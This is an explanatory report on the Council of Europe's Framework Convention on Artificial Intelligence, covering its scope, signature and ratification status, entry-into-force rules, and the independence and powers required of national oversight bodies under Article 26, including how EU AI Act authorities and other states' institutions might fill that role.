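# Oversight bodies and cooperation duties in the Council of Europe's AI convention

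## What is the convention, and whom does it bind?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is an international treaty that commits the states that join it to keep activities across the life of an AI system, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024) published the text as number 225 in its treaty series and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The organisation describes it on its overview page as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and as a response to gaps that fast technical change may open in existing law. By late November 2026 it had 21 signatories and two ratifications, too few for it to enter into force.

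The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation of 46 member states, based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU states are also members. The EU can pass laws that apply directly in its member states, such as its 2024 AI Act, but the Council of Europe cannot. It works largely through treaties, such as its best known, the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, and each treaty binds only those that ratify it. Its member governments make decisions together in the Committee of Ministers.

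### Origin and framework character

Work on the convention began in 2019, when an ad hoc committee of the Council of Europe started to examine whether such a treaty was feasible. In December 2021, the committee delivered a paper on the possible elements of a legal framework. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, took over in 2022 and negotiated the text. The 46 member states negotiated alongside the EU, represented by the European Commission, and eleven non-member states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024.

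The Council of Europe (2024) published an official commentary, the Explanatory Report, with the treaty. It records much of what the drafters meant but carries less weight than the articles. Its opening paragraphs state that it is meant to help readers understand the treaty and is not an authoritative interpretation of it. Where the articles are terse, as they often are, the report is still the best evidence of what the negotiating states thought they had agreed.

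A framework convention sets general duties and leaves each Party (a state, or the EU, for which the treaty is in force) to carry them out through its own law. The preamble recognises the convention as a framework and foresees further instruments on specific issues. Under Article 1(2), each Party must "adopt or maintain" suitable legislative, administrative or other measures to carry out the convention, and must grade them by how severe and probable the harm is.

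According to the Explanatory Report, the words "adopt or maintain" allow a Party to pass new law or rely on law it already has, and either may be equally sufficient. The measures need not be specific to AI, so a general statute on discrimination or data protection can count. They need not be statutes either, and under the report a Party may use administrative measures, interpretative guidance, circulars, court decisions or agreements with industry, as it thinks fit.

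The convention does not create new human rights. The drafters wanted it to help states apply their existing obligations to AI. It also does not ban any use of AI outright. Article 16(4) requires each Party to assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium, a ban or some other measure, but leaves the decision to that Party. Two states could therefore both comply with quite different domestic rules, so anyone checking compliance has to look at national law as well as the treaty.

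### Public authorities and private companies

The convention takes its definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which revised it in November 2023. The definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Article 3 limits the treaty to activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and treats the public and private sectors differently.

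Article 3(1)(a) requires each Party to apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. The drafters understood "public authority" to mean any public-law body, from a supranational institution to a municipality, and private persons when they exercise official powers. The Explanatory Report extends the duty to work under contract and to public procurement. A company that screens benefit claims for a city council would fall under Article 3(1)(a), but not when it sells similar software to a bank.

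The bank falls under Article 3(1)(b), which covers all other private actors. A Party must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that conforms with the convention's object and purpose. It can do so by applying Chapters II to VI to those actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each state must declare its choice when it signs or when it deposits its ratification.

Those five chapters hold most of the convention's substance:

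- Chapter II contains the general duties to protect human rights and democratic processes.
- Chapter III sets out principles such as transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability.
- Chapter IV deals with remedies, including the information a person needs to contest a decision and a way to complain.
- Chapter V requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks.
- Chapter VI covers implementation, including public consultation and digital literacy.

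A state that takes the second option still has a binding duty. The Explanatory Report says that addressing a risk requires actual measures, not just acknowledgement. The same paragraph adds that the duty does not necessarily require legislation and that states may use voluntary measures. On that reading, a government could meet the duty partly through industry commitments, provided that it does not cut back its other international obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

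The 23 October 2026 copy of the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a government record of the treaty's status, lists only three declarations on private actors. These differ more than the two-way choice would suggest.

When Norway signed the convention, it declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors. It attached no conditions and named no particular law.

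The EU chose the same option when it ratified, but tied it to the AI Act, through which it will apply the chapters to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union. It added that other EU law may also contribute. In practice, the EU's commitment on the private sector depends heavily on the AI Act's scope and how well the authorities enforce it.

Ukraine chose the other option. In its declaration, it promises "other appropriate measures" in words that largely repeat Article 3, but it does not identify any, so a company in Ukraine could not learn from the declaration which rules to expect.

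A Party may amend its declaration at any time, and the drafters expected states that begin with "other appropriate measures" to develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector evolves. But the article neither requires Parties to move towards the fuller option nor sets a date for reviewing the choice.

Private companies do not escape oversight altogether, even though the duty to set up oversight bodies, in Article 26, is in Chapter VII, outside the chapters that a state may extend to private actors. Article 26 applies to each Party, whatever its declaration, and concerns compliance with "the obligations in this Convention", which include the duty to address private-sector risks. The declaration changes the standard that an oversight body would apply. In Norway, the body would assess private AI activities against five chapters of principles and obligations, while in Ukraine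 it would use whatever measures the government had chosen.

### What falls outside

Article 3 also removes three fields from the convention, wholly or in part, and the wording differs for each.

The convention excludes national defence entirely. The drafters took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's remit. Other international law still applies to military AI.

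A Party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but it may choose to. This exclusion depends on the purpose of the activity, whoever carries it out, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an intelligence agency. Excluded activities must still respect international human rights law and the state's democratic institutions. According to the Explanatory Report, the convention still covers dual-use systems intended for other purposes. It also covers ordinary police work against crime, including threats to public security, as long as national security interests are not at stake. Article 3 does not specify who decides where ordinary policing ends and national security begins, so a government that defines national security broadly could put a good deal of activity beyond an oversight body's reach.

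The third exclusion covers research and development on systems not yet available for use. It does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, as a trial of face recognition on real passers-by might. The drafters expected a system, once available for use, to comply in principle with the convention, including in how it was designed and developed. Two provisions apply even to excluded research: Article 13, on controlled environments for testing, and Article 25(2), under which Parties exchange information on risks that arise in research.

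### Who has signed and who has ratified

Signing the convention shows political support and an intention to consider joining, but a state becomes a Party only if it also ratifies, accepts or approves the convention, as Article 30(2) requires. In the meantime, under the general law of treaties, a signatory should not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it is not yet bound by the duties in the articles.

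The October copy of the Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories. Fifteen are member states of the Council of Europe: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Five are states from other regions: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The other is the EU. Albania was the most recent to sign, on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

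None of the 27 EU member states, including France and Germany, has signed individually. The convention can still cover their territory in future, because the EU declared that, within the Union's competence, the convention is to apply wherever the EU treaties do.

The EU was the first to ratify, on 15 May 2026, at a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch list shows no other ratification, but it is slightly out of date. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) for October records that Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October 2026, less than eleven months after signing, and it was the first member state to do so. Bosnia had made no declaration on private actors by 23 October, so one was due with its ratification, but the October page does not mention its content. The November page of *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026),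 as it stood on 26 November, shows no further signature or ratification of the AI convention.

The United Kingdom and Norway have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and France has not signed it. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) wrongly reports that all three had ratified it and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025. The Council of Europe's overview page can also mislead, since it lists the EU under "Parties". The EU has consented to be bound, but it becomes a Party in the full sense only when the treaty enters into force.

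### When the convention would start to apply

Under Article 30(3), the convention enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Bosnia and Herzegovina's counts towards both. Three more ratifications are therefore needed, at least two of them from member states. If Canada, Japan and the United States ratified next, the convention would still not enter into force, because only one of the five would be a member state.

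Once both conditions hold, the convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed. For example, if the fifth ratification came on 10 December 2026 and the five included three member states, the three months would end on 10 March 2027 and the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. A signatory that ratified later would wait for the same period, counted from the date it deposited its ratification.

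After that, the Committee of Ministers may invite a non-member state that took no part in the negotiations to join, but only with the unanimous consent of the existing Parties. The convention permits only one reservation, which lets federal states limit their obligations to fit the constitutional division of powers between central and regional governments, as long as the central government itself applies the convention. A Party can withdraw from the convention at any time, and its withdrawal takes effect after a similar three-month interval.

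### The articles on oversight and cooperation

Six articles cover oversight of compliance and the duties states have to one another and to the public. Under Article 19, each Party is to seek to ensure that important questions about AI are considered, as appropriate, through public discussion and consultation. Article 20 requires Parties to encourage and promote digital literacy and skills in all parts of the population, including expert skills for people who assess and reduce AI risks. Article 23 creates the Conference of the Parties, where their representatives follow up on how states apply the convention. Under Article 24, each Party must report to the Conference within two years of becoming a Party and periodically afterwards. Article 25 commits Parties to cooperate and, as appropriate, to exchange information about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.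 Article 26 requires each Party to establish or designate at least one effective mechanism to oversee compliance, and to ensure that it works independently and impartially and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs.

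## How independent and how powerful must an oversight body be?

Article 26 requires oversight bodies to be independent and to have sufficient powers, but it does not require a separate institution or specify any particular power. National law would largely determine whether such a body could hold a government to account.

### The duty to set up oversight

Under Article 26(1) of the Council of Europe convention, parties "shall establish or designate one or more effective mechanisms" for oversight. This is a firm obligation, without the qualifiers "as appropriate" or "seek to ensure".

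"Establish or designate" means that a Party may create a body or give the task to one it already has. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, the drafters wanted each Party to review its existing bodies first, since AI is in use almost everywhere and all Parties already have institutions that protect human rights. A Party may then expand or adapt those institutions' functions, or set up new structures "if appropriate". Designating an existing body is not enough on its own, because the conditions in Article 26(2) apply to both existing and new bodies. A government that named its ombudsman as the oversight mechanism would satisfy Article 26(1), but it would still breach Article 26(2) if it gave the office nobody able to examine an AI system.

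"One or more" allows a single national body or several that divide the work by sector. "Mechanism" is broader than "authority" and can cover a function inside a larger institution, so the article does not require a free-standing agency.

Article 26(2) requires each Party to ensure that its oversight mechanisms work "independently and impartially" and have the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". The two adverbs describe how a body behaves rather than its legal status. What is "necessary" depends on the body's task, so the test is whether a particular body in a particular country can find out if the obligations are met. Under the Explanatory Report, expertise includes knowledge of human rights as well as technical knowledge. The drafters also regarded powers, expertise and resources as safeguards of independence. This is reasonable because an office that depends on a ministry or a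 supplier to explain how a system works cannot easily contradict them.

### National law as the standard

Article 26(2) describes the body's task as overseeing compliance with the obligations "as given effect by the Parties". It is not quite clear in English which words this phrase qualifies, but it is clear in the equally authentic French text, because "telles qu'elles ont été mises en œuvre" agrees grammatically with "obligations". The body therefore oversees compliance with the obligations as its own country has implemented them.

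This matters because a Party may implement much of the convention through guidance, circulars or agreements with industry. For example, a government might carry out its transparency duty with a circular that asks ministries to publish a list of their AI systems. The oversight body could check whether they had done so, but it would have a weaker basis for objecting that the convention calls for more than a list.

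Article 26(1) can also be read more broadly, because it omits the limiting phrase and refers to "the obligations in this Convention". These include the duty in Article 1(2) to adopt or maintain appropriate measures, so on this reading the body could also report that the government had implemented an article badly. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report supports the narrower reading, since its commentary on Article 8 describes Article 26 as concerning obligations to which Parties have given effect "in their domestic legal system". But the narrower reading cannot hold if a Party has implemented nothing, because its body would then have nothing to check and the mechanism could not be called effective. A Party may also give its body the broader mandate, because Article 22 allows more protection than the convention requires.

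### Oversight of AI systems under Article 8

Article 8 of the convention also uses the word "oversight", but for requirements that fall on the people who build and use AI. Each Party must have adequate transparency and oversight requirements for activities across the life of an AI system, adjusted to the context and the risk. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report lists many forms these requirements could take, including audits, certification, ethical guidelines, tools that detect bias, and review by humans.

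A rule that a doctor must check an AI system's triage decisions would be a measure under Article 8. A body that checks whether hospitals follow the rule, and whether the health ministry enforces it, would be carrying out oversight under Article 26. One institution may serve under both articles, since the list under Article 8 also includes data protection authorities, equality bodies and national human rights institutions. But a Party could not meet Article 26 with a code of practice or a technical standard alone, because neither is a body that can exercise duties independently.

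### Can the body sit inside government?

Paragraph 142 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report sets the standard of functional independence. An oversight body needs "a sufficient degree of distance from relevant actors" in the executive and the legislature to do its work effectively. The same paragraph accepts several types of functional independence, including "oversight functions embedded within particular government bodies" that assess or supervise AI, so a body may be part of the executive even though it must keep its distance from it.

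The drafters allowed this flexibility because the negotiating states, which included countries well beyond Europe, had different legal systems. Some countries supervise public administration through independent agencies, while others rely more on inspectorates or audit offices within government. A rule requiring a separate institution could have kept some states from joining. Reviewers inside government also have a practical advantage, because they can examine a system before a ministry buys it, whereas an outside authority may hear of it only after someone complains. Legal separation also does not guarantee independence, since a government can underfund a separate agency.

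One argument for making the body independent of government is that much of its work will consist of checking the state, because Article 3(1)(a) applies the whole convention to public authorities. For example, a welfare ministry might use AI to flag benefit claims for possible fraud. If a unit of the same ministry reviews the system, and the minister appoints the unit's head, sets its budget and approves its reports, the staff have strong reasons to avoid an embarrassing finding, and claimants would have little reason to trust a favourable one.

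The treaty's wording partly supports both sides. It refers to "mechanisms" that "exercise their duties independently", which leaves room for a protected unit within a larger body. But Parties "shall ensure" that independence, and the welfare ministry's unit would fail the test as long as the minister controlled its findings. The example in the Explanatory Report does not change this, because it illustrates functional independence and so presupposes distance from the "relevant actors", who are most naturally the officials and politicians responsible for the AI under review. Where the Explanatory Report and the article conflict, the article prevails.

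Embedding an oversight body in government is therefore lawful in principle, but only if its reviewers are protected from interference. At a minimum, the people responsible for an AI system should not be able to instruct the reviewers, suppress their findings or dismiss them for an unwelcome conclusion. A unit in the finance ministry could review the welfare ministry's system more credibly than the welfare ministry's own staff could, although both would still answer to the same cabinet. The convention does not specify any of these protections, so a government could claim functional independence without putting them in law.

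The commentary explains independence only as distance from the executive and the legislature, and does not mention the companies that develop and sell AI. The wording of Article 26(2) does not limit independence to those two branches. A body that drew most of its money or staff from the industry it checks would struggle to show that it acted impartially.

### Powers that the article does not name

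Article 26 does not mention a power to investigate, demand documents, order changes, stop a system or impose a fine. It also does not specify who appoints and dismisses the body's leaders, who sets its budget, or whether it may publish its findings.

Two older instruments are more precise. Convention 108+ is the Council of Europe's data protection convention as modernised in 2018, and its Article 15 deals with supervisory authorities. The Paris Principles, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1993, are the international standard for national human rights institutions.

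| | AI convention, Article 26 | Convention 108+, Article 15 | Paris Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Must act independently and impartially | Complete independence; may neither seek nor accept instructions | Mandate in the constitution or a statute; pluralist membership |
| Investigation and documents | "Necessary powers" | Powers of investigation | May hear anyone and obtain any information it needs |
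| Orders to change or stop a practice | "Necessary powers" | Powers of intervention and decisions on violations | None required; makes recommendations |
| Fines | Not mentioned | May impose administrative sanctions | None required |
| Individual complaints | Not mentioned | Must deal with them | Optional |
| Appointment and dismissal | Not mentioned | Not specified in the article | Appointment by an official act for a set term |
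| Budget | "Necessary" resources | Necessary resources | Adequate funding, free of financial control that could affect independence |
| Publication | Not mentioned | Must publish periodic reports | May publicise its opinions and recommendations |

Convention 108+ gives an authority the means to enforce the law, while the Paris Principles focus on protecting an institution from the government and leave it to rely on persuasion. A body could therefore fully satisfy the Paris Principles and still be unable to order a ministry to switch off an AI system.

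It is hard to argue that "necessary powers" includes every power listed in Convention 108+, because the Council of Europe had that list available and its member states did not copy it. The duties are also worded differently: authorities under Convention 108+ are responsible for ensuring compliance, whereas bodies under the AI convention are to oversee it. A body can oversee compliance while a court or another regulator enforces the rules.

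The word "necessary" still sets some minimum. According to paragraph 141 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, the Parties have discretion on the understanding that the bodies should have sufficient powers to oversee effectively. Access to information is the clearest minimum, because a body cannot oversee a system if the operator may withhold its records. A power to report findings to someone able to act on them is arguably another. Powers to impose fines or order a system stopped are harder to derive from the text. Article 16(4) leaves the decision on bans and moratoria to each Party and gives the oversight body no role in it.

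### Information and complaints under Article 14

Article 14, on remedies, supplies part of what Article 26 lacks. Article 14(2)(a) requires each Party to have measures ensuring that relevant information about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and provided to "bodies authorised to access that information". Article 14(2)(b) requires this information to be sufficient for affected people to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed. Article 14(2)(c) requires "an effective possibility" for them to complain to competent authorities.

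In the case of the welfare ministry, a claimant who lost benefits after an AI system flagged the claim should be able to learn enough to challenge the decision, and have somewhere to file a complaint. A complaint could also alert an oversight body to a fault that affects thousands of other claims.

But Article 14 does not require the oversight body to be one of the authorised bodies or competent authorities. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report says only that the authorities that handle complaints may include the oversight mechanism, for which it wrongly cites Article 25, on international cooperation. The error is probably left over from the July 2023 draft, where Article 25 was the oversight article.

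Other limits come from the Explanatory Report's commentary on thresholds, under which each Party decides whether a system has a "significant" effect on human rights and what it means for AI to have "substantially informed" a decision. A Party may also restrict disclosure in the interest of public order or security, within the limits of human rights law. Because Article 14 is in Chapter IV, a Party that chose "other appropriate measures" for the private sector need not apply the article to companies acting on their own account.

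Article 14(1) gives states some reason to grant an oversight body more than advisory powers. It requires effective remedies for human rights violations, to the extent that a state's international obligations already require them. The drafters understood an effective remedy as one that can directly put the situation right. If the oversight body can only make recommendations, a court or another authority must be able to provide that remedy.

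### How the wording changed

Across the drafts, the body's remit grew as its institutional form became looser. In its paper on the elements of a treaty (Council of Europe, 2021), the committee that preceded the negotiators proposed that they consider provisions to define the powers and tasks of national supervisory authorities and ensure their independence, expertise, staff and resources.

The first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), kept the term "national supervisory authorities". Their main task was to supervise compliance with the rules on risk and impact assessment. The same article required Parties to have efficient procedures for imposing a moratorium or ban on an AI system.

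In January 2023, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dropped these procedures from the article on supervisory authorities. The chapter on risk still provided for bans where a "competent domestic authority" considered them appropriate and necessary. The supervisory authorities still focused on risk assessment. They had to be "independent and impartial in the exercise of their duties" and have sufficient resources and trained personnel, but the draft did not list their powers.

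ENNHRI, the European network of national human rights institutions, and Equinet, the network of equality bodies, asked for oversight authorities to have formal as well as functional independence in their *Joint ENNHRI-Equinet Statement to the Council of Europe Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2023). They wanted the authorities to be able to investigate, intervene, handle individual complaints, issue decisions and, as appropriate, impose administrative sanctions. They also wanted the commentary to stress access to all necessary information, including source code, under strict confidentiality. They based these proposals on Convention 108+.

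The largest change came in July, when the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) replaced "national supervisory authorities" with "effective mechanisms". The new article covered all the convention's obligations and, unlike the January article, included "necessary powers" and "expertise". But both paragraphs limited the obligations to those that Parties had given effect to "in their domestic legal system". The chair had drafted the article with the secretariat's help, and the committee had not yet discussed it.

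The Council of Europe's December 2023 draft removed the domestic-law limit from the first paragraph and shortened it in the second to "as given effect by the Parties". It also changed "oversee and supervise" to "oversee". The first two paragraphs stayed essentially the same in the final treaty, but Article 14 lost a clause that would have let people complain to the oversight mechanism itself. That clause was in square brackets, which marked text not yet agreed, and the final article refers to "competent authorities" instead of the oversight mechanism.

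The human rights institutions obtained a reference to powers but not the list they requested in April, and the commentary provides only for functional independence. Neither Article 26 nor its commentary mentions source code. The reasons for these choices are hard to establish because states did much of the drafting behind closed doors. According to *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the civil liberties group Statewatch that draws on Euractiv's reporting, civil society was excluded from the drafting at the request of the United States, which wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Observers could still comment in plenary meetings, and Equinet's *Safeguarding equality in Europe* records that Equinet did so in February 2023.

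### Criticism of the result

When the negotiations ended in March 2024, Equinet (2024) still supported a binding treaty and recalled that it had repeatedly stressed independent oversight. It also regretted what had happened to "critical elements" that the negotiators had already agreed on.

Other critics focused on the treaty's scope, which determines what an oversight body can check. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly unanimously approved an opinion on the draft, based on a report by the Icelandic member Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir. The Assembly called the separate approach to the private sector "a significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the convention fully to companies. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, called the draft a "missed opportunity" to create a strong and effective legal framework, according to CADE's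 *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty*. The regulator's representatives sat in the EU's delegation to the talks, so it had some inside knowledge.

ECNL's *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024) is harsher, comparing the treaty to an "(empty) eggshell". ECNL, a group that works on civil society law, had represented the Council of Europe's conference of international non-governmental organisations in the process. The comparison goes too far for Article 26, which binds Parties to create independent oversight. It is a fairer description of the oversight bodies' powers, which states can make broad or narrow.

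In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Stoyanova explains the convention's approach without defending it, arguing that negotiation within the Council of Europe shaped how the treaty covers public authorities and private actors. The drafters' reason, given in the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, is that countries differ and already have supervisory bodies. This is a good reason to let states choose the institution, but a weaker reason for leaving out a short list of minimum powers. Convention 108+ sets such powers and still lets states choose the authority.

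PACE hoped that the Conference of the Parties would interpret the convention dynamically and improve practice over time through reporting and peer pressure. The Conference could, for example, recommend minimum powers for oversight bodies. Its recommendations would not be binding, but the drafters expected Parties to take them into account in good faith.

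## Which national bodies could do the job?

No existing institution that could take on this oversight covers the whole convention. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report describes "a real possibility" (paragraph 144) that several authorities will share the work across sectors. It gives data protection authorities, equality bodies and national human rights institutions as examples. Ombuds institutions and product safety regulators could also do the job, or a government could instead create an AI regulator or use a unit of its own administration.

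### The candidates

Of the existing national bodies, data protection authorities come closest to being ready to enforce the convention. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they act with complete independence, handle individual complaints, obtain information from ministries and companies, and can ban a use of personal data. But they have no authority over a system that processes no personal data. Most AI systems that make decisions about individuals do process such data, but one that generates large numbers of replies to a public consultation might not.

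National human rights institutions have the widest remit, since they can take up any human right and often comment on democratic institutions too. But they may have no power beyond making recommendations, and few employ engineers.

Equality bodies deal only with discrimination. Two EU directives of 2024 require member states to give them independence, adequate resources and the means to investigate by June 2026. Ombuds institutions investigate complaints about public administration and can usually see the files, but their investigations end with a recommendation, and they mostly have no authority over private companies.

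Market surveillance authorities check whether products meet legal requirements, and the EU AI Act extends their work to AI. They have the strongest technical powers on the list, but their independence varies. Hungary gave the role to its Minister for Enterprise Development, according to an overview updated on 17 June 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. It is hard to see how a minister could be functionally independent when reviewing the government's own AI.

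A new AI regulator could have a mandate written for the convention, but it would take time and money to build. Spain set up an AI supervisory agency in 2023 as an autonomous part of its digital ministry. A Polish bill would create a Commission on Development and Safety of AI. Judging by its name, the commission might have to promote the AI industry as well as supervise it, which could make it slow to find fault with the industry.

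Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat is a unit inside government that manages the federal administration. It requires departments to assess the impact of an automated decision system before they start using it.

The ratings below are judgements about a typical office of each kind.

| Candidate | Independence | Powers | Expertise | Resources | Share of the convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | High | High: access, bans, often fines | Data and automated decisions | Moderate, with many other tasks | Large, but only where AI uses personal data |
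| National human rights institution | High if it meets the Paris Principles | Low to moderate: inquiries and advice | Strong on rights, weak on technology | Usually low | Largest |
| Equality body | Moderate to high | Moderate | Discrimination law | Usually low | Mainly equality and related remedies |
| Ombuds institution | High | Good access to files, no orders | Public administration | Moderate | Public sector |
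| Market surveillance authority | Uneven | High: access, correction, withdrawal | Strong on products, thinner on rights | Uneven | Whatever product and AI law covers |
| New AI regulator | Depends on its statute | Depends on its statute | Can recruit for both fields | Costly to build | Potentially all |
| Unit inside government | Low without legal protection | Early access, sometimes a veto | Government systems | Depends on its ministry | Public sector |

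A state that wanted to move quickly would have good reason to choose its data protection authority, which can already stop an unlawful system, but no body would then oversee the duties on democratic processes and public consultation. A stronger arrangement would make the human rights institution responsible for the whole convention, give it technical staff and a legal right to documents, and leave enforcement to the data protection and market surveillance authorities. Article 26 allows this division.

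### The EU's route through the AI Act

The EU plans to rely on authorities it already has. Under Article 3 of the proposed decision to ratify, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), the Union would implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. In EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025), the European Commission says it considers the Act's enforcement system fully consistent with the convention's oversight requirements and will itself ensure monitoring at Union level. The Commission is the EU's executive, so oversight independent of the executive has to come from elsewhere in the system.

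The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed part of that system in July 2026 by amending the AI Act. The amended articles divide supervision among four kinds of authority, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

**National market surveillance authorities** supervise most AI systems. Article 70 of the Act requires them to act independently and impartially, with adequate resources and staff who understand both fundamental rights and AI. Its wording is very close to that of the convention's Article 26(2). The authorities can see a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and its source code if other checks have proved insufficient. If a system breaks the rules, they must require the operator to correct or withdraw it within 15 working days at most. They can also act against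 a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights.

For AI in policing, migration, justice and elections, the Act requires states to choose the data protection authority or another body that meets equivalent conditions. Welfare benefits are not on that list, so in Hungary the minister could supervise an AI system used for them.

**Bodies protecting fundamental rights** under Article 77 are existing institutions, such as equality bodies, that enforce EU rights law. They can obtain documents about high-risk systems and, if these are not enough, ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. Since the EU's 2026 amendment, they must request the documents from that authority, which has to supply them without undue delay. This could spare a small equality body a dispute with a software company, but it makes that body dependent on the authority.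 The amendment leaves intact any power these bodies have under other laws to approach companies directly.

**The European Data Protection Supervisor** oversees AI that the EU's own institutions use. It can fine them under certain conditions, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

**The AI Office**, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. It also has exclusive responsibility for many systems whose provider built the underlying model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. This responsibility covers the provider, but extends to users only if they belong to the provider's corporate group. If a ministry bought such a system, the AI Office would supervise the vendor and a national authority would supervise the ministry.

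Resources are a weak point. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new enforcement powers were about to begin. In October, Uuk (2026) described criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. National governments must report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff, and whether these are adequate.

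Many member states are also late in designating their national authorities, which they had to do by 2 August 2025. By 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors outside testing bodies. Twelve had done part of the work and six had designated neither. All 27 had named their Article 77 bodies, but the number per country ranged from one in Hungary and Latvia to 20 in Belgium, Germany and Spain.

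The count has probably risen since. Germany's law took effect on 29 July and gives the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a central role, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). The Greek parliament passed its bill on 16 July, according to iefimerida's *Υπερψηφίστηκε το σχέδιο Νόμου για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026).

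Denmark is harder to classify. The Institute counts it among the nine because of a 2025 law, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that the country had not yet designated a national supervisor and had no route for complaints. The two accounts may concern different parts of the Act.

### Duties that the AI Act authorities may miss

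Article 5 of the convention requires measures that seek to protect democratic institutions, the separation of powers, judicial independence and people's ability to form opinions freely. The AI Act covers part of this, because its high-risk list includes certain systems used in courts and elections. For the rest, the Commission's memorandum, in the EU Monitor version, refers to the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and to the EU's rules on political advertising. Those laws have their own enforcers, so a market surveillance authority would have little authority over a platform algorithm that pushed one party's messages. None of the four kinds of authority is responsible for checking whether a government uses AI to weaken its parliament.

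The Act also reserves most of its duties for high-risk systems, while the convention covers any AI activity that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A city's tool for ranking housing repairs might harm disabled tenants but not be on the high-risk list. The data protection authority or equality body might still be able to act under other laws.

Some of the convention's duties fall on the state itself. Each Party must promote digital literacy, seek public discussion of important questions and assess whether certain uses of AI call for a ban. The AI Act's national authorities supervise those who supply and use AI systems, so they have no clear mandate to report that their own government has neglected these duties. A human rights institution or parliamentary ombudsman would be better placed to do so.

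The European Union's amending regulation postpones the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as welfare and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If the convention enters into force before these rules apply, the EU will have to provide effective oversight while many of the rules its authorities are meant to enforce are not yet in effect.

### What signatories outside the EU have done

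The convention does not require a state to announce which body it has designated under Article 26. The three private-actor declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database, from the EU, Norway and Ukraine, do not name one. Several signatories have set up or planned AI authorities, but for other reasons. Such an authority would become an oversight mechanism under the convention only if the state gave it that task and met the conditions in Article 26(2).

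Norway has gone furthest with a supervisor for the AI Act, which it expects to apply through the European Economic Area. According to the Future of Life Institute, it has chosen its communications authority, Nkom, as national coordinator. In June 2026, the Act did not yet apply in Norway, and the government expected its implementing law to take effect that summer. Nkom could oversee much of the private sector, where Norway has promised to apply Chapters II to VI of the convention to companies. For the convention's broader duties, Norway also has a national human rights institution that reports to parliament.

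Switzerland has linked its plans to the convention more directly. In February 2025, its government, the Federal Council, announced that it would ratify the treaty and ordered a draft law, covering supervision among other subjects, for consultation by the end of 2026. The federal data protection commissioner can order federal bodies and companies to change or stop their processing of personal data, but not cantonal authorities, which have their own supervisors. The Swiss human rights institution, which opened in 2023, does not handle individual complaints. Switzerland would therefore have to either give one body new powers or share the job among several, including cantonal authorities.

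When the United Kingdom signed the convention in September 2024, it said it would work with regulators, the devolved governments and local authorities on implementation. This fits its 2023 policy of leaving AI to existing regulators. Its AI Security Institute is a research body inside a ministry that tests advanced models. It is sometimes mistaken for a regulator but has no power to supervise a welfare office.

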